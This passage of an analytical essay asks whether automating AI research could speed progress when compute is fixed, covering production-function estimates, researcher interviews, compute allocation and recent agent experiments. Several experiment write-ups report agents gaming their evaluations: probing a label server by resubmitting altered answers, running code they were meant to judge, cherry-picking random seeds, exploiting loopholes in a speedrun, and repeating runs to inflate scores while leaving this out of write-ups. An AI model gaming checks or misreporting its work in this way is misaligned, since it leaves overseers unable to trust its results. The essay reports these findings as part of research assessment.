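The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The constant would absorb the error if the true ratio were fixed at some other value, but a ratio that changed over time would distort both estimates. Development's share of Olmo's compute rose, which suggests that the ratio does change.

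The assumption is especially damaging to the second version, because it fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments in advance. The estimate then depends on how headcount changed and uses no information about whether companies ran more or fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version could be badly wrong.

The first version is not robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, its estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the boundary between substitutes and complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with Cunningham and other colleagues, calls the earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes an experiment in which a company would give teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or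 both.

Davidson argues that the number of near-frontier experiments does not limit progress. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. But the number of researchers grew over the same period. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that some of the apparent progress in software may also have depended on rising compute, as the gains from the Transformer did. Steady past progress therefore doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

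Better prediction from small runs would help under either version. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth the size of frontier runs, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments as they could at full size. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant. If AI labour improved it enough to make runs at a thousandth of frontier size as informative as runs at a hundredth are now, a company could run ten times as many useful experiments with the same chips.

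### Five researchers' guesses

The figure of 900 comes from Forethought's March 2024 interviews with five AI researchers. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, thinking 30 times as fast. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on additional chips. The scenario therefore assumes more compute than one in which compute is fixed.

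Each researcher guessed how long a given amount of normal progress would take. Dividing one by the other gives these speed-ups:

| Researcher | 3 to 5 years of progress | 10 years of progress | 30 to 60 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | – |
| 5 | 3 | 5 to 10 | – |

Forethought summarises the range of guesses as 2 to 20 times. In the production function with α = 0.5 and 900 times the labour, a speed-up of 2 implies ρ = −1 and one of 20 implies ρ ≈ −0.07. The guesses are therefore compatible with nearly every disputed value of ρ. They also concern AI progress as a whole, part of which comes from growing compute, so they aren't direct estimates of how much faster researchers would find better methods.

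The researchers did agree on the main bottleneck, which most of them identified as the time experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. They expected small experiments to gain more than large ones, because a small experiment often takes longer to code than to run. Suppose that two experiments each need 40 hours of human work, but one runs for an hour and the other for 400 hours. A copy that thinks 30 times as fast does the work in 1.3 hours:

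- Small experiment: from 41 hours to 2.3, or about 18 times faster.
- Large experiment: from 440 hours to 401, or about 1.1 times faster.

Fixing bugs more quickly also helps large experiments less, because teams usually find most of the bugs in small trials first.

The interviewees disagreed most about how much compute companies waste today. Researcher 5 thought eliminating every bug would make experiments 5% faster, while researchers 3 and 4 guessed two to five times faster. Guesses about the speedup from running experiments at smaller scales whenever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold. One interviewee thought near-perfect experimental design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing experiments better could matter a great deal.

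The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own networks, so the sample is small and probably biased. Forethought thinks the five best represent researchers who expect fast progress, so it is more notable that one of them guessed a speed-up of only 1.5 over the first few years.

### Dividing research into tasks

Making AI better at some research tasks is different from having it take over more of them, but treating labour as a single input hides this difference. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), builds a model around three quantities: the share of tasks that machines (laboratory equipment as well as AI) perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

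In the main example, machines account for a third of research spending, and the tasks combine as a harmonic mean, in which the lowest values dominate. If machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. The remaining tasks took two thirds of the budget, so progress speeds up by a factor of 1.5 once only they limit it. The team can then spend the saved third on those tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5.

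The second factor applies only if money can buy more of whatever is scarce. If the bottleneck is a fixed stock of chips, a company with the same spending shares would gain a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.25.

AI can do much better by taking over more of the human tasks. If h is the fraction of those tasks that people still do, and machines are infinitely productive at everything else, the limit is:

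speed-up = (2h/3)^(−2)

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A system that is brilliant at a quarter of human research tasks achieves much less than one that is very good at nearly all of them. Jones expects enormous gains from superintelligent AI in pure mathematics or software design, where almost all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modest gains in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are a large share of the work. Machine learning includes both kinds of work. Proving a theorem about wide networks is mostly thinking, as in pure mathematics, while testing a design at frontier scale requires a large experiment, as in particle physics.

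The results depend on the harmonic mean. Jones bases this choice partly on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found bottlenecks about as strong as the harmonic mean implies in the median field. That study compared teams of different people, so it may not apply when machines replace them. As more intuitive evidence, Jones notes that computers can finish in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much.

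### The slow-company argument

Greenblatt approaches the question from the opposite direction in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by asking what would happen to a company that lost most of its labour. The argument compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
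| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median | Today's mix | The world's best 100 |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why cutting labour would slow progress so much more than adding labour would speed it up.

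Greenblatt makes some allowance for the difficulty of coordinating large teams. The number of employees rises fivefold in the first step and 50-fold in the second, but with the assumed penalties for crowding, each step increases useful labour about threefold.

The production function could explain the asymmetry. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, cutting labour to a thirtieth makes progress 9.4 times slower, while raising it 30-fold makes progress only 3.2 times faster. Greenblatt considers a similar objection, using the example of a wheat field that would suffer badly from losing most of its water but gain little from a flood.

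Greenblatt replies that nothing suggests today's balance between labour and compute is special. Research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the field kept advancing. Aliens who had our chips but thought more slowly than we do could also argue that more labour would hardly help them, and they would be wrong. He is right that we shouldn't assume human researchers happen to be at the point where returns to extra labour collapse. However, a queue of experiments waiting for chips is some evidence of how close a company is to that point, and the aliens would presumably have no such queue.

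One commenter on the post objected that the history of compute is irrelevant if the real bottleneck is the number of near-frontier experiments, which did not grow. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could choose a smaller frontier, such as a final run of 10²⁵ FLOP. This would give up perhaps a factor of 1,000 in training compute, but leave enough compute for many experiments close to the size of the final run. Greenblatt equates this loss to a little over four years of algorithmic progress, and the commenter agreed that the strategy was plausible.

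Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s per researcher and no time to finish an ordinary pretraining run. Today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. If researchers had always been this scarce, the field would have automated much more of its searching and designed faster training runs, so SlowCorp could do more than today's methods suggest. This weakens the comparison, because few people have reliable intuitions about how such a field would work.

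A third worry is that AI research groups would duplicate each other's work. A thousand groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each, and somebody would still have to combine their results. The commenter who raised this worry thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one, which is a fairly small disagreement.

### Chips for AI labour or for experiments

So far, we have assumed that the extra labour uses none of the chips available for experiments. In practice, a company with a fixed number of chips must divide them between running AI researchers and running the experiments those researchers propose.

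Suppose that using every research chip for AI labour would add 900 times the company's present human labour. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the results are:

| Share of chips for AI labour | Total labour | Compute left for experiments | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | 2.4 |
| 12% | 109 | 0.88 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 451 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 811 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

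The best share of chips to use for AI labour is about 12%. The company then progresses 3.5 times as fast, compared with 4.8 times when the labour needed no chips of its own. Using half the chips for AI labour is no better than using 1%, and using 90% makes progress slower than before. The best share depends heavily on the type of research. It is a little over half when α = 0.05, which gives a speed-up of about 118 times, and about 3% when α = 0.9, which gives a speed-up of only 1.2 times.

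Economists have done little research on how to divide compute among its uses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models when AI labour can replace human labour but leaves that question to future research.

OpenAI reported in its announcement *GPT‑5.6* (2026) that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI didn't publish the current share, which could still be small. It also noted that such figures do not measure research progress on their own.

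By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, $600 would rent an H100 for 200 to 400 hours. The agents probably use less chip time than that, since customer prices normally include a profit margin. Even so, if many researchers use agents this heavily, the agents take up chips that could have run many small experiments.

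OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, so agents have not yet crowded out experiments. But OpenAI's compute grew a lot over that period, and the company expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

An accidental test suggests that chips are already scarce at OpenAI. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Increased use by other models quickly offset about 85% of the drop. This shows that researchers had plenty of other runs to start, but not how valuable those runs were.

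A truly fixed stock of chips is hypothetical. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. In the production function, quadrupling compute also quadruples the ceiling. A company with α = 0.9 would gain far more from one year of such growth than from any amount of extra labour.

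## What AI systems have done in theory and in small experiments

By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. In small experiments, they had beaten human researchers at some tasks and done badly at others. If compute were the only limit on AI labour, AI systems should do best in theory, nearly as well in experiments that fit on one chip, and worst where progress depends on large runs. The record partly fits this pattern, but AI systems have failed at some small experiments, so something besides compute must also limit them.

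### A proof about learning curves

A learning curve shows how an algorithm's average error changes as it gets more examples. More data can increase this error. A linear model with 100 coefficients, fitted to noisy data by least squares, may predict much worse after 100 examples than after 50. With exactly 100 examples, only one set of coefficients fits them all, and these are often very large. An algorithm is monotone if an extra example never makes it worse on average.

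Loog, Mey and Viering, who study learning curves, had highlighted an open problem about the very simple case of fitting a normal distribution (a bell curve) by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) proves that the learning curve for maximum likelihood is monotone in several settings. Variants of GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, produced all the proofs. Sellke and Yin prompted the model to keep developing results, then checked and wrote up its proofs, but gave it no proof strategy.

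The one-dimensional case shows what there is to prove. Suppose that the data have a known mean of 0 and a true variance of 1. We estimate the variance by v, the average of n squared samples. Using v instead of the true variance adds this much to the average loss on new data:

extra loss = ½(1/v − 1 + ln v)

An estimate of 2 adds 0.10 and an estimate of 0.5 adds 0.15, so halving the variance is worse than doubling it. Averaging over all possible samples gives, for n of at least 3:

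R(n) = 1/(n − 2) + ½[ψ(n/2) − ln(n/2)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, a standard function whose value is always a little below the logarithm.

| Examples | 1/(n − 2) | ½[ψ(n/2) − ln(n/2)] | Average extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | −0.184 | 0.816 |
| 4 | 0.500 | −0.135 | 0.365 |
| 5 | 0.333 | −0.107 | 0.227 |
| 10 | 0.125 | −0.052 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.0102 | −0.0050 | 0.0052 |

Each extra example shrinks the positive term, which lowers the loss, and also shrinks the negative term, which raises it. A proof has to show that the positive term always shrinks faster. The slope of R(n) is −1/(n − 2)² + ¼ψ′(n/2) − 1/(2n). Since ψ′(m) is known to be less than 1/m + 1/m², ¼ψ′(n/2) is less than 1/(2n) + 1/n². The slope is therefore below −1/(n − 2)² + 1/n², which is always negative.

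Sellke and Yin's results also cover the harder case of normal distributions in many dimensions. But the proof of the simplest case takes only a few lines, so the question may have stayed open mainly because few people had worked on it. Abundant AI labour should be good at answering questions like this.

This would have been hard to settle by experiment. Going from 100 examples to 101 lowers the average extra loss by about 0.00005, while the loss varies between samples by about 0.007. Detecting the difference with reasonable confidence would take more than 100,000 repeats at each size. That many repeats are easy to run when fitting a bell curve, but impractical for a network that takes an hour to train, since they would take more than 100,000 hours of training at each size.

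### OpenAI's manuscripts and linear programming

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to *New Math from OpenAI*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven.

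A success rate of one in eleven is very useful in mathematics if failures are easy to discard, though it would be poor for an engineer. By the count of the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers include proof code that a computer can check. Checking those proofs takes little human time, although someone still has to confirm that the code states the intended theorem.

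A result from November is closer to the algorithms used in machine learning. OpenAI released an AI-discovered, strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of minimising a linear function under linear constraints. Unlike earlier efficient algorithms, it doesn't need more arithmetic steps when the input numbers have more digits. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). OpenAI released a solution to the other on the same day.

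The algorithm won't make training cheaper. Training a neural network means minimising a non-convex loss with no linear constraints, and gradient descent only has to find a good solution, not the exact optimum. Still, the result is strong evidence of what AI labour can do, because researchers had worked for decades on the problem it solves without settling it.

### What a proof leaves undone

Someone has to choose assumptions that fit real networks. Sellke and Yin's theorems assume that the data come from the family of distributions being fitted. No language model satisfies this assumption, because no setting of its parameters reproduces how people write web pages. Gradient descent also stops before reaching the maximum-likelihood solution.

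Theorists studying the neural tangent kernel made assumptions that fit standard networks poorly, and it took experiments to show this. An AI system would not have discovered the poor fit by proving more theorems about the kernel.

Someone also has to turn a theorem into a prediction about a network and test it. For most learning theory this takes little compute, so AI agents could probably do much of the work. Choosing which simplification to study is harder to delegate, because proof checkers can't test whether an assumption is a good one. Much of the difficulty in learning theory is finding a problem that is both solvable and relevant to real networks, but in OpenAI's release the model started from a supplied list of problems.

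### Autoresearch and speedruns

When the goal is to improve a single number, a small experiment can check an AI system's work almost as a proof checker does. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had an AI agent improve the training code of a small GPT-2-style model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes the experiment, which Karpathy called autoresearch. The agent changed the code, trained the model for about five minutes on one H100, and kept the change if it lowered the loss. In about two days it tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%.

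Seven hundred five-minute runs take 58 GPU-hours, which would cost between $90 and $175 at the chip prices Epoch AI assumed, not counting the cost of running the agent. Karpathy had tuned this code by hand and missed all 20 changes, so the agent did useful work for very little money.

The changes were modest, and included new constants for the AdamW optimiser and an extra multiplier in the attention layers. Some were changes to the random seed, which is a warning sign because a new seed can improve a result by luck without improving the method. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not novel research, and found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

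The NanoGPT speedrun gives a longer record of human and AI contributions to the same problem. In 2025 AI agents were still poor at the speedrun. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 19 improvements that people had made, starting each time from the previous record's code. Without hints, the agents recovered no more than about a fifth of the human speed-up, and they struggled even when given detailed descriptions of the changes.

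By spring 2026, AI systems had helped to set four of the contest's 77 records. Cunningham and Shetty describe two of the AI contributions. One replaced slow Python loops with library calls, saving about 1.2% of the time, and the other merged two operations on the chip, saving about 0.9%. Muon had saved 21%. Matching the contest's whole speed-up, from 45 minutes to 1.4, would take nearly 290 improvements of 1.2%. This comparison is a little unfair because the AI systems arrived after people had found most of the large gains. An automated search by the company Prime Intellect has since beaten its own human baseline on the speedrun.

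Newer models have also done well on the image-classification speedrun, where the goal is to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible on one A100. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compares Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It reports that Fable set a new record and also exploited loopholes in the task.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

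The most impressive result in small experiments comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They work on AI safety, and asked how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to label the data. This imitates a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student 4 billion. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

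gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy after training on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

In an invented example, the teacher gets 60% right and a student trained on correct labels gets 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 0.23 of the 20-point gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a fraction of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code. They reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000 in total. Each training run took less than two hours, and a server that held the correct labels scored every submission.

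The human baseline was fairly weak, since the researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit without limit, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test data. To check for this, the team applied two of the methods to new datasets. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only on mathematics.

The agents cheated in ways that nobody on the team had predicted. They changed a single answer, resubmitted, and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. On coding problems, where the models were supposed to judge whether a program was correct, the agents ran the program instead. They also tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best.

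The team tried one of the better methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the small experiments, on Anthropic's production system with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, so the small-scale success had not yet produced a useful result at large scale. The team suspects that the large model's own judgements were drawn out badly, which makes this a weak test of whether the method could transfer.

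The team also helped at the start by giving each agent a different broad direction. The group then improved faster and finished with better results than when all nine agents chose their own directions. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *FML-bench*, had similarly found that older models working on eight small research problems did better when they tried a wide variety of ideas than when they kept refining one.

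### Epoch AI's test of inventing a method

Karpathy's agent and Anthropic's agents both had a score to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test that also used a score but set a harder target. The models had to invent a method as good as one that people had recently invented. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, about fifty times as many as autoresearch used.

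Sol reached 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Its method slowed training, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this and excluding gains that broke the rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 reached 2%, which amounts to no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If repeated runs of one method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average score 1.5 points above the method's mean. The write-ups barely mentioned the repeats or left them out, so Epoch AI's staff had to check everything by hand.

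While the study was under way, newer models came out that already knew about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing it, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. In 2024, a researcher interviewed by Owen had worried about this kind of error, where an agent reports that a working method has failed. Fable 5 also fell short of the original when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

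So besides lacking the idea, the agents had trouble carrying it out, which takes persistence and the ability to tell whether a method is bad or just badly tuned. This is only one task, and SDPO may be unusually hard to get working.

### Research questions without a score

Many research projects have no number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The questions were how far language models' personas can be controlled, and how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

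An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS on each of two research questions. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and a separate budget for chips. The researchers who had originally spent months on the same questions reviewed the papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken chip environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to step in only to fix one software bug. Before the test, Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their collaborators. Nearly all those who answered the question were wrong to expect that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

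The agents failed because they chose poorly what to do. On the persona question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the tabular question, it tried six ideas on small or artificial datasets and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap" from the evidence.

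Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. An AI reviewer read their drafts about fifteen times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never went back to look for a better approach.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent did find a realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and began testing its main idea properly only when most of the money was gone. It again made no new contribution.

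The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, they published the reviews and many of the logs, and the papers' main faults are easy to recognise. For example, both papers were longer than the conference allows.

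### Cheap checking or research judgement

None of these experiments used anything close to a large training run, yet their outcomes were very different.

| Experiment | Who or what judged the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Loss after five minutes of training | Time to match GPT-2 cut by 11% |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Server with hidden labels | 0.97 of the gap recovered, against 0.23 for people |
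| InnovationEval | Test scores, which varied between runs | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
| Two NeurIPS questions | The original authors | Both papers rejected |

One explanation is that AI labour helps most where checking a result takes few resources. Cunningham and colleagues expect bigger gains in making finished models run faster or getting better answers from them than in designing architectures, which take many resources to verify. They reasoned from first principles and had no data to test this, but later results mostly fit. AI systems have done best in mathematics, where a program can check a proof, and next best in tasks with a quick automatic score. They did worst where several experts had to read and judge the work.

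Easy checking may help in two ways. An agent can try many things and keep what works, and developers can train models on tasks that a program can mark. Models might therefore be better at mathematics partly because they were trained on it.

The rival explanation is that agents lack research judgement and collect only the easy gains. Cunningham and Shetty compare them to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but reaches only the lower branches. If a fraction λ of the apples is within the robot's reach, the share still on the tree is:

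remaining = λe^(−hx − ay) + (1 − λ)e^(−hx)

Here x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and h and a are the rates at which they find apples. With invented values of λ = 0.3, h = 0.1 and a = 1:

| Amount spent | Picked by people alone | Picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 18% | 26% |
| 4 | 33% | 29% |
| 10 | 63% | 30% |

The agents are ahead at first and then stall. The first unit of spending on them adds 19 points and the second adds only 7, so doubling the spending does not double the gain. In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty loosely guess that, as of March 2026, an agent's contribution to an already optimised problem was worth roughly a week of skilled human labour, and in another they guess a month.

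METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared agents using 2024 models with human experts on research-engineering problems. The agents were ahead after two hours, but the experts were ahead after eight. The agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but most of their solutions were no better than the starting code.

The apple-picking model fits autoresearch and the speedrun patches very well. It fits the weak-to-strong result less well, because closing nearly the whole gap is not a small gain, even against a modest baseline. It fits mathematics worst. In early 2026 people could still say that AI systems were solving only the easiest open problems, and Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao to that effect, but finding the linear programming algorithm was clearly not one of those. The model can still fit if newer systems reach much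 higher branches, and Tao did expect each new generation to solve more. If so, the limit the model describes may not last long.

The two NeurIPS questions are the best evidence that judgement matters separately from checking. The agents had an AI reviewer that cost little to consult and correctly identified many of the faults, but it did not help them. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewer may reject every paper, since it was never given a good one. InnovationEval also supports the view that judgement matters separately, because the agents had a score available and still fell far short.

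But these explanations overlap, because good judgement reduces the number of checks needed. In autoresearch, where a trial takes five minutes, about one change in 35 worked, so each success took about three hours on one chip. If a trial of a post-training method took 100 GPU-hours, each useful change would take 3,500 GPU-hours at the same success rate, which is more than Epoch AI gave each model. A researcher whose ideas work one time in five would need only 500. Poor judgement therefore wastes little compute when trials are short, but far more as they get longer.

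Cunningham and Shetty expect few easy gains for agents in pretraining, because it takes so long to learn whether a change works at scale that researchers have to think hard before trying one. So how easily a machine-learning experiment can be checked often depends on how much compute it needs. Theory is the exception, since checking a proof takes almost no compute, however deep the theorem is.

Newer tests have not settled the dispute. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (November 2026) reported that all five models tested fell below the target on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems. Agents have 12 hours and H100 chips, and must devise their own experiments and measures of success. The result agrees with those from NeurIPS, but an agent that must invent its own measure both needs judgement and lacks an easy way to check its work, so either explanation could account for the shortfall.

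In the full title of its update from the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR warns that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Any of the failures above could be out of date within a few model releases.

A more informative test would give agents a clear score and make each trial expensive. OpenRSI, a research group with partners at several American universities, is preparing such tasks from real model-development projects. Its pretraining task uses models of up to 2.5 billion parameters, which are tiny by commercial standards, but one attempt still takes 18,432 H100-hours, more than 300 times what autoresearch used. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, each attempt would cost $28,000 to $55,000.

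## Whether fast progress in the cheap areas speeds up AI as a whole

An AI agent with perfect research judgement would still need a lot of compute for OpenRSI's pretraining task. But it could also work on problems that take almost no chips. Some researchers think that this could speed up AI as a whole, for three reasons:

1. Some directions of research need little compute.
2. AI labour can make those directions go much faster.
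3. Their results improve frontier models.

If all three are true, AI progress should accelerate even if nobody buys more chips. Better models would do better research, which would lead to even better models. Researchers call this loop a software intelligence explosion if it keeps speeding up on a fixed stock of hardware.

### Cheap research and AI labour

Much research needs little compute, at least until someone has to confirm the result, as with Muon and the Transformer. Barnett's catalogue suggests that discovery itself now takes more compute than it used to. Abundant labour in the areas that need little compute could therefore leave a company with more promising ideas than it has the chips to test.

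AI systems have sped up some of this research, mainly where a program can check the results. They have been poor at choosing what to do on open-ended questions, and their progress slows once they have found the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study of the NanoGPT speedrun, where human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. An agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped once it had spent a few thousand dollars. That result comes from a single run, and a stronger model might get much further.

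### Carrying results over to frontier models

A result from small experiments is useful to a frontier developer only if it holds in a large model, and many don't. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The method that Anthropic's automated researchers found for weak-to-strong supervision gave no clear benefit when the team tried it on a production model.

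Other methods do work in large models but give most of their benefit only as training compute grows. Cunningham and colleagues compare two formulas for a model's capability C, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T both start at 10, each formula gives 100. Suppose AI researchers raise A to 100 while the chips stay the same. The first formula then gives 1,000, but the second still gives 100, because the company can't train a model large enough to benefit from the better algorithms. The second formula is deliberately extreme, but Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that real progress partly resembles it, since most of the progress they measured depended on scale.

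Developers may have found so many scale-dependent methods because they were scaling up. A company with a fixed number of chips would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, and abundant AI labour could help it search. Economists call this response to incentives directed technical change. Epoch AI's Anson Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, and asks why nobody has found them already. Part of the answer is that companies whose compute was growing severalfold a year had little reason to try. But university researchers have been short of chips for years, and they haven't found a way to match frontier models with only a handful of chips.

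Better data might avoid the problem. Ho thinks a shortage of training compute may restrict data improvements less than new algorithms, and that building better reinforcement learning environments could conceivably be enough for an explosion. AI agents can write such environments, and a program can often check whether they work. But finding out whether training on them improves a large model takes more compute, and Mohri and colleagues' work on filtering shows that the best dataset can change with scale.

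Exact speed-ups such as FlashAttention almost certainly carry over to large training runs, and they also help other research. If training code becomes twice as fast, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Progress in research that needs little compute can therefore speed up research that needs large training runs.

### When a model needs every part and when one is enough

Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which takes 50 units of compute, and that AI labour can improve only the second. Cunningham and colleagues write the overall efficiency A as:

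1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here 1/A₁ and 1/A₂ are the amounts of compute the two processes use, and their sum is the total. A tenfold efficiency gain in the second process cuts its compute from 50 to 5 and the total from 100 to 55, so the whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the second process needed no compute, the total would still be 50.

The result is very different if either process could produce the model by itself. The developer would simply use the cheaper one.

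| Gain in the second process | Overall gain if the model needs both | Overall gain if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 100 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | Unlimited |

Forethought's Tom Davidson calls these the "weakest link" and "strongest link" pictures, and thinks the second is a reasonable view of AI research. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, improve the scaffolding around finished models, or use models to produce training data for their successors. A shortage of compute can stop progress only if it blocks all these routes. Each route has its own elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, and Davidson expects companies to end up using the one where labour most easily replaces compute.

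Some AI research can make progress without frontier-scale pretraining runs, but the different routes to progress are not complete substitutes. Scaffolding, for example, can't give a model knowledge that it never learned. Routes can be substitutes at one level and depend on each other at another. A developer may have many ways to improve post-training and need only one of them to work, but still need a good pretrained model to start from.

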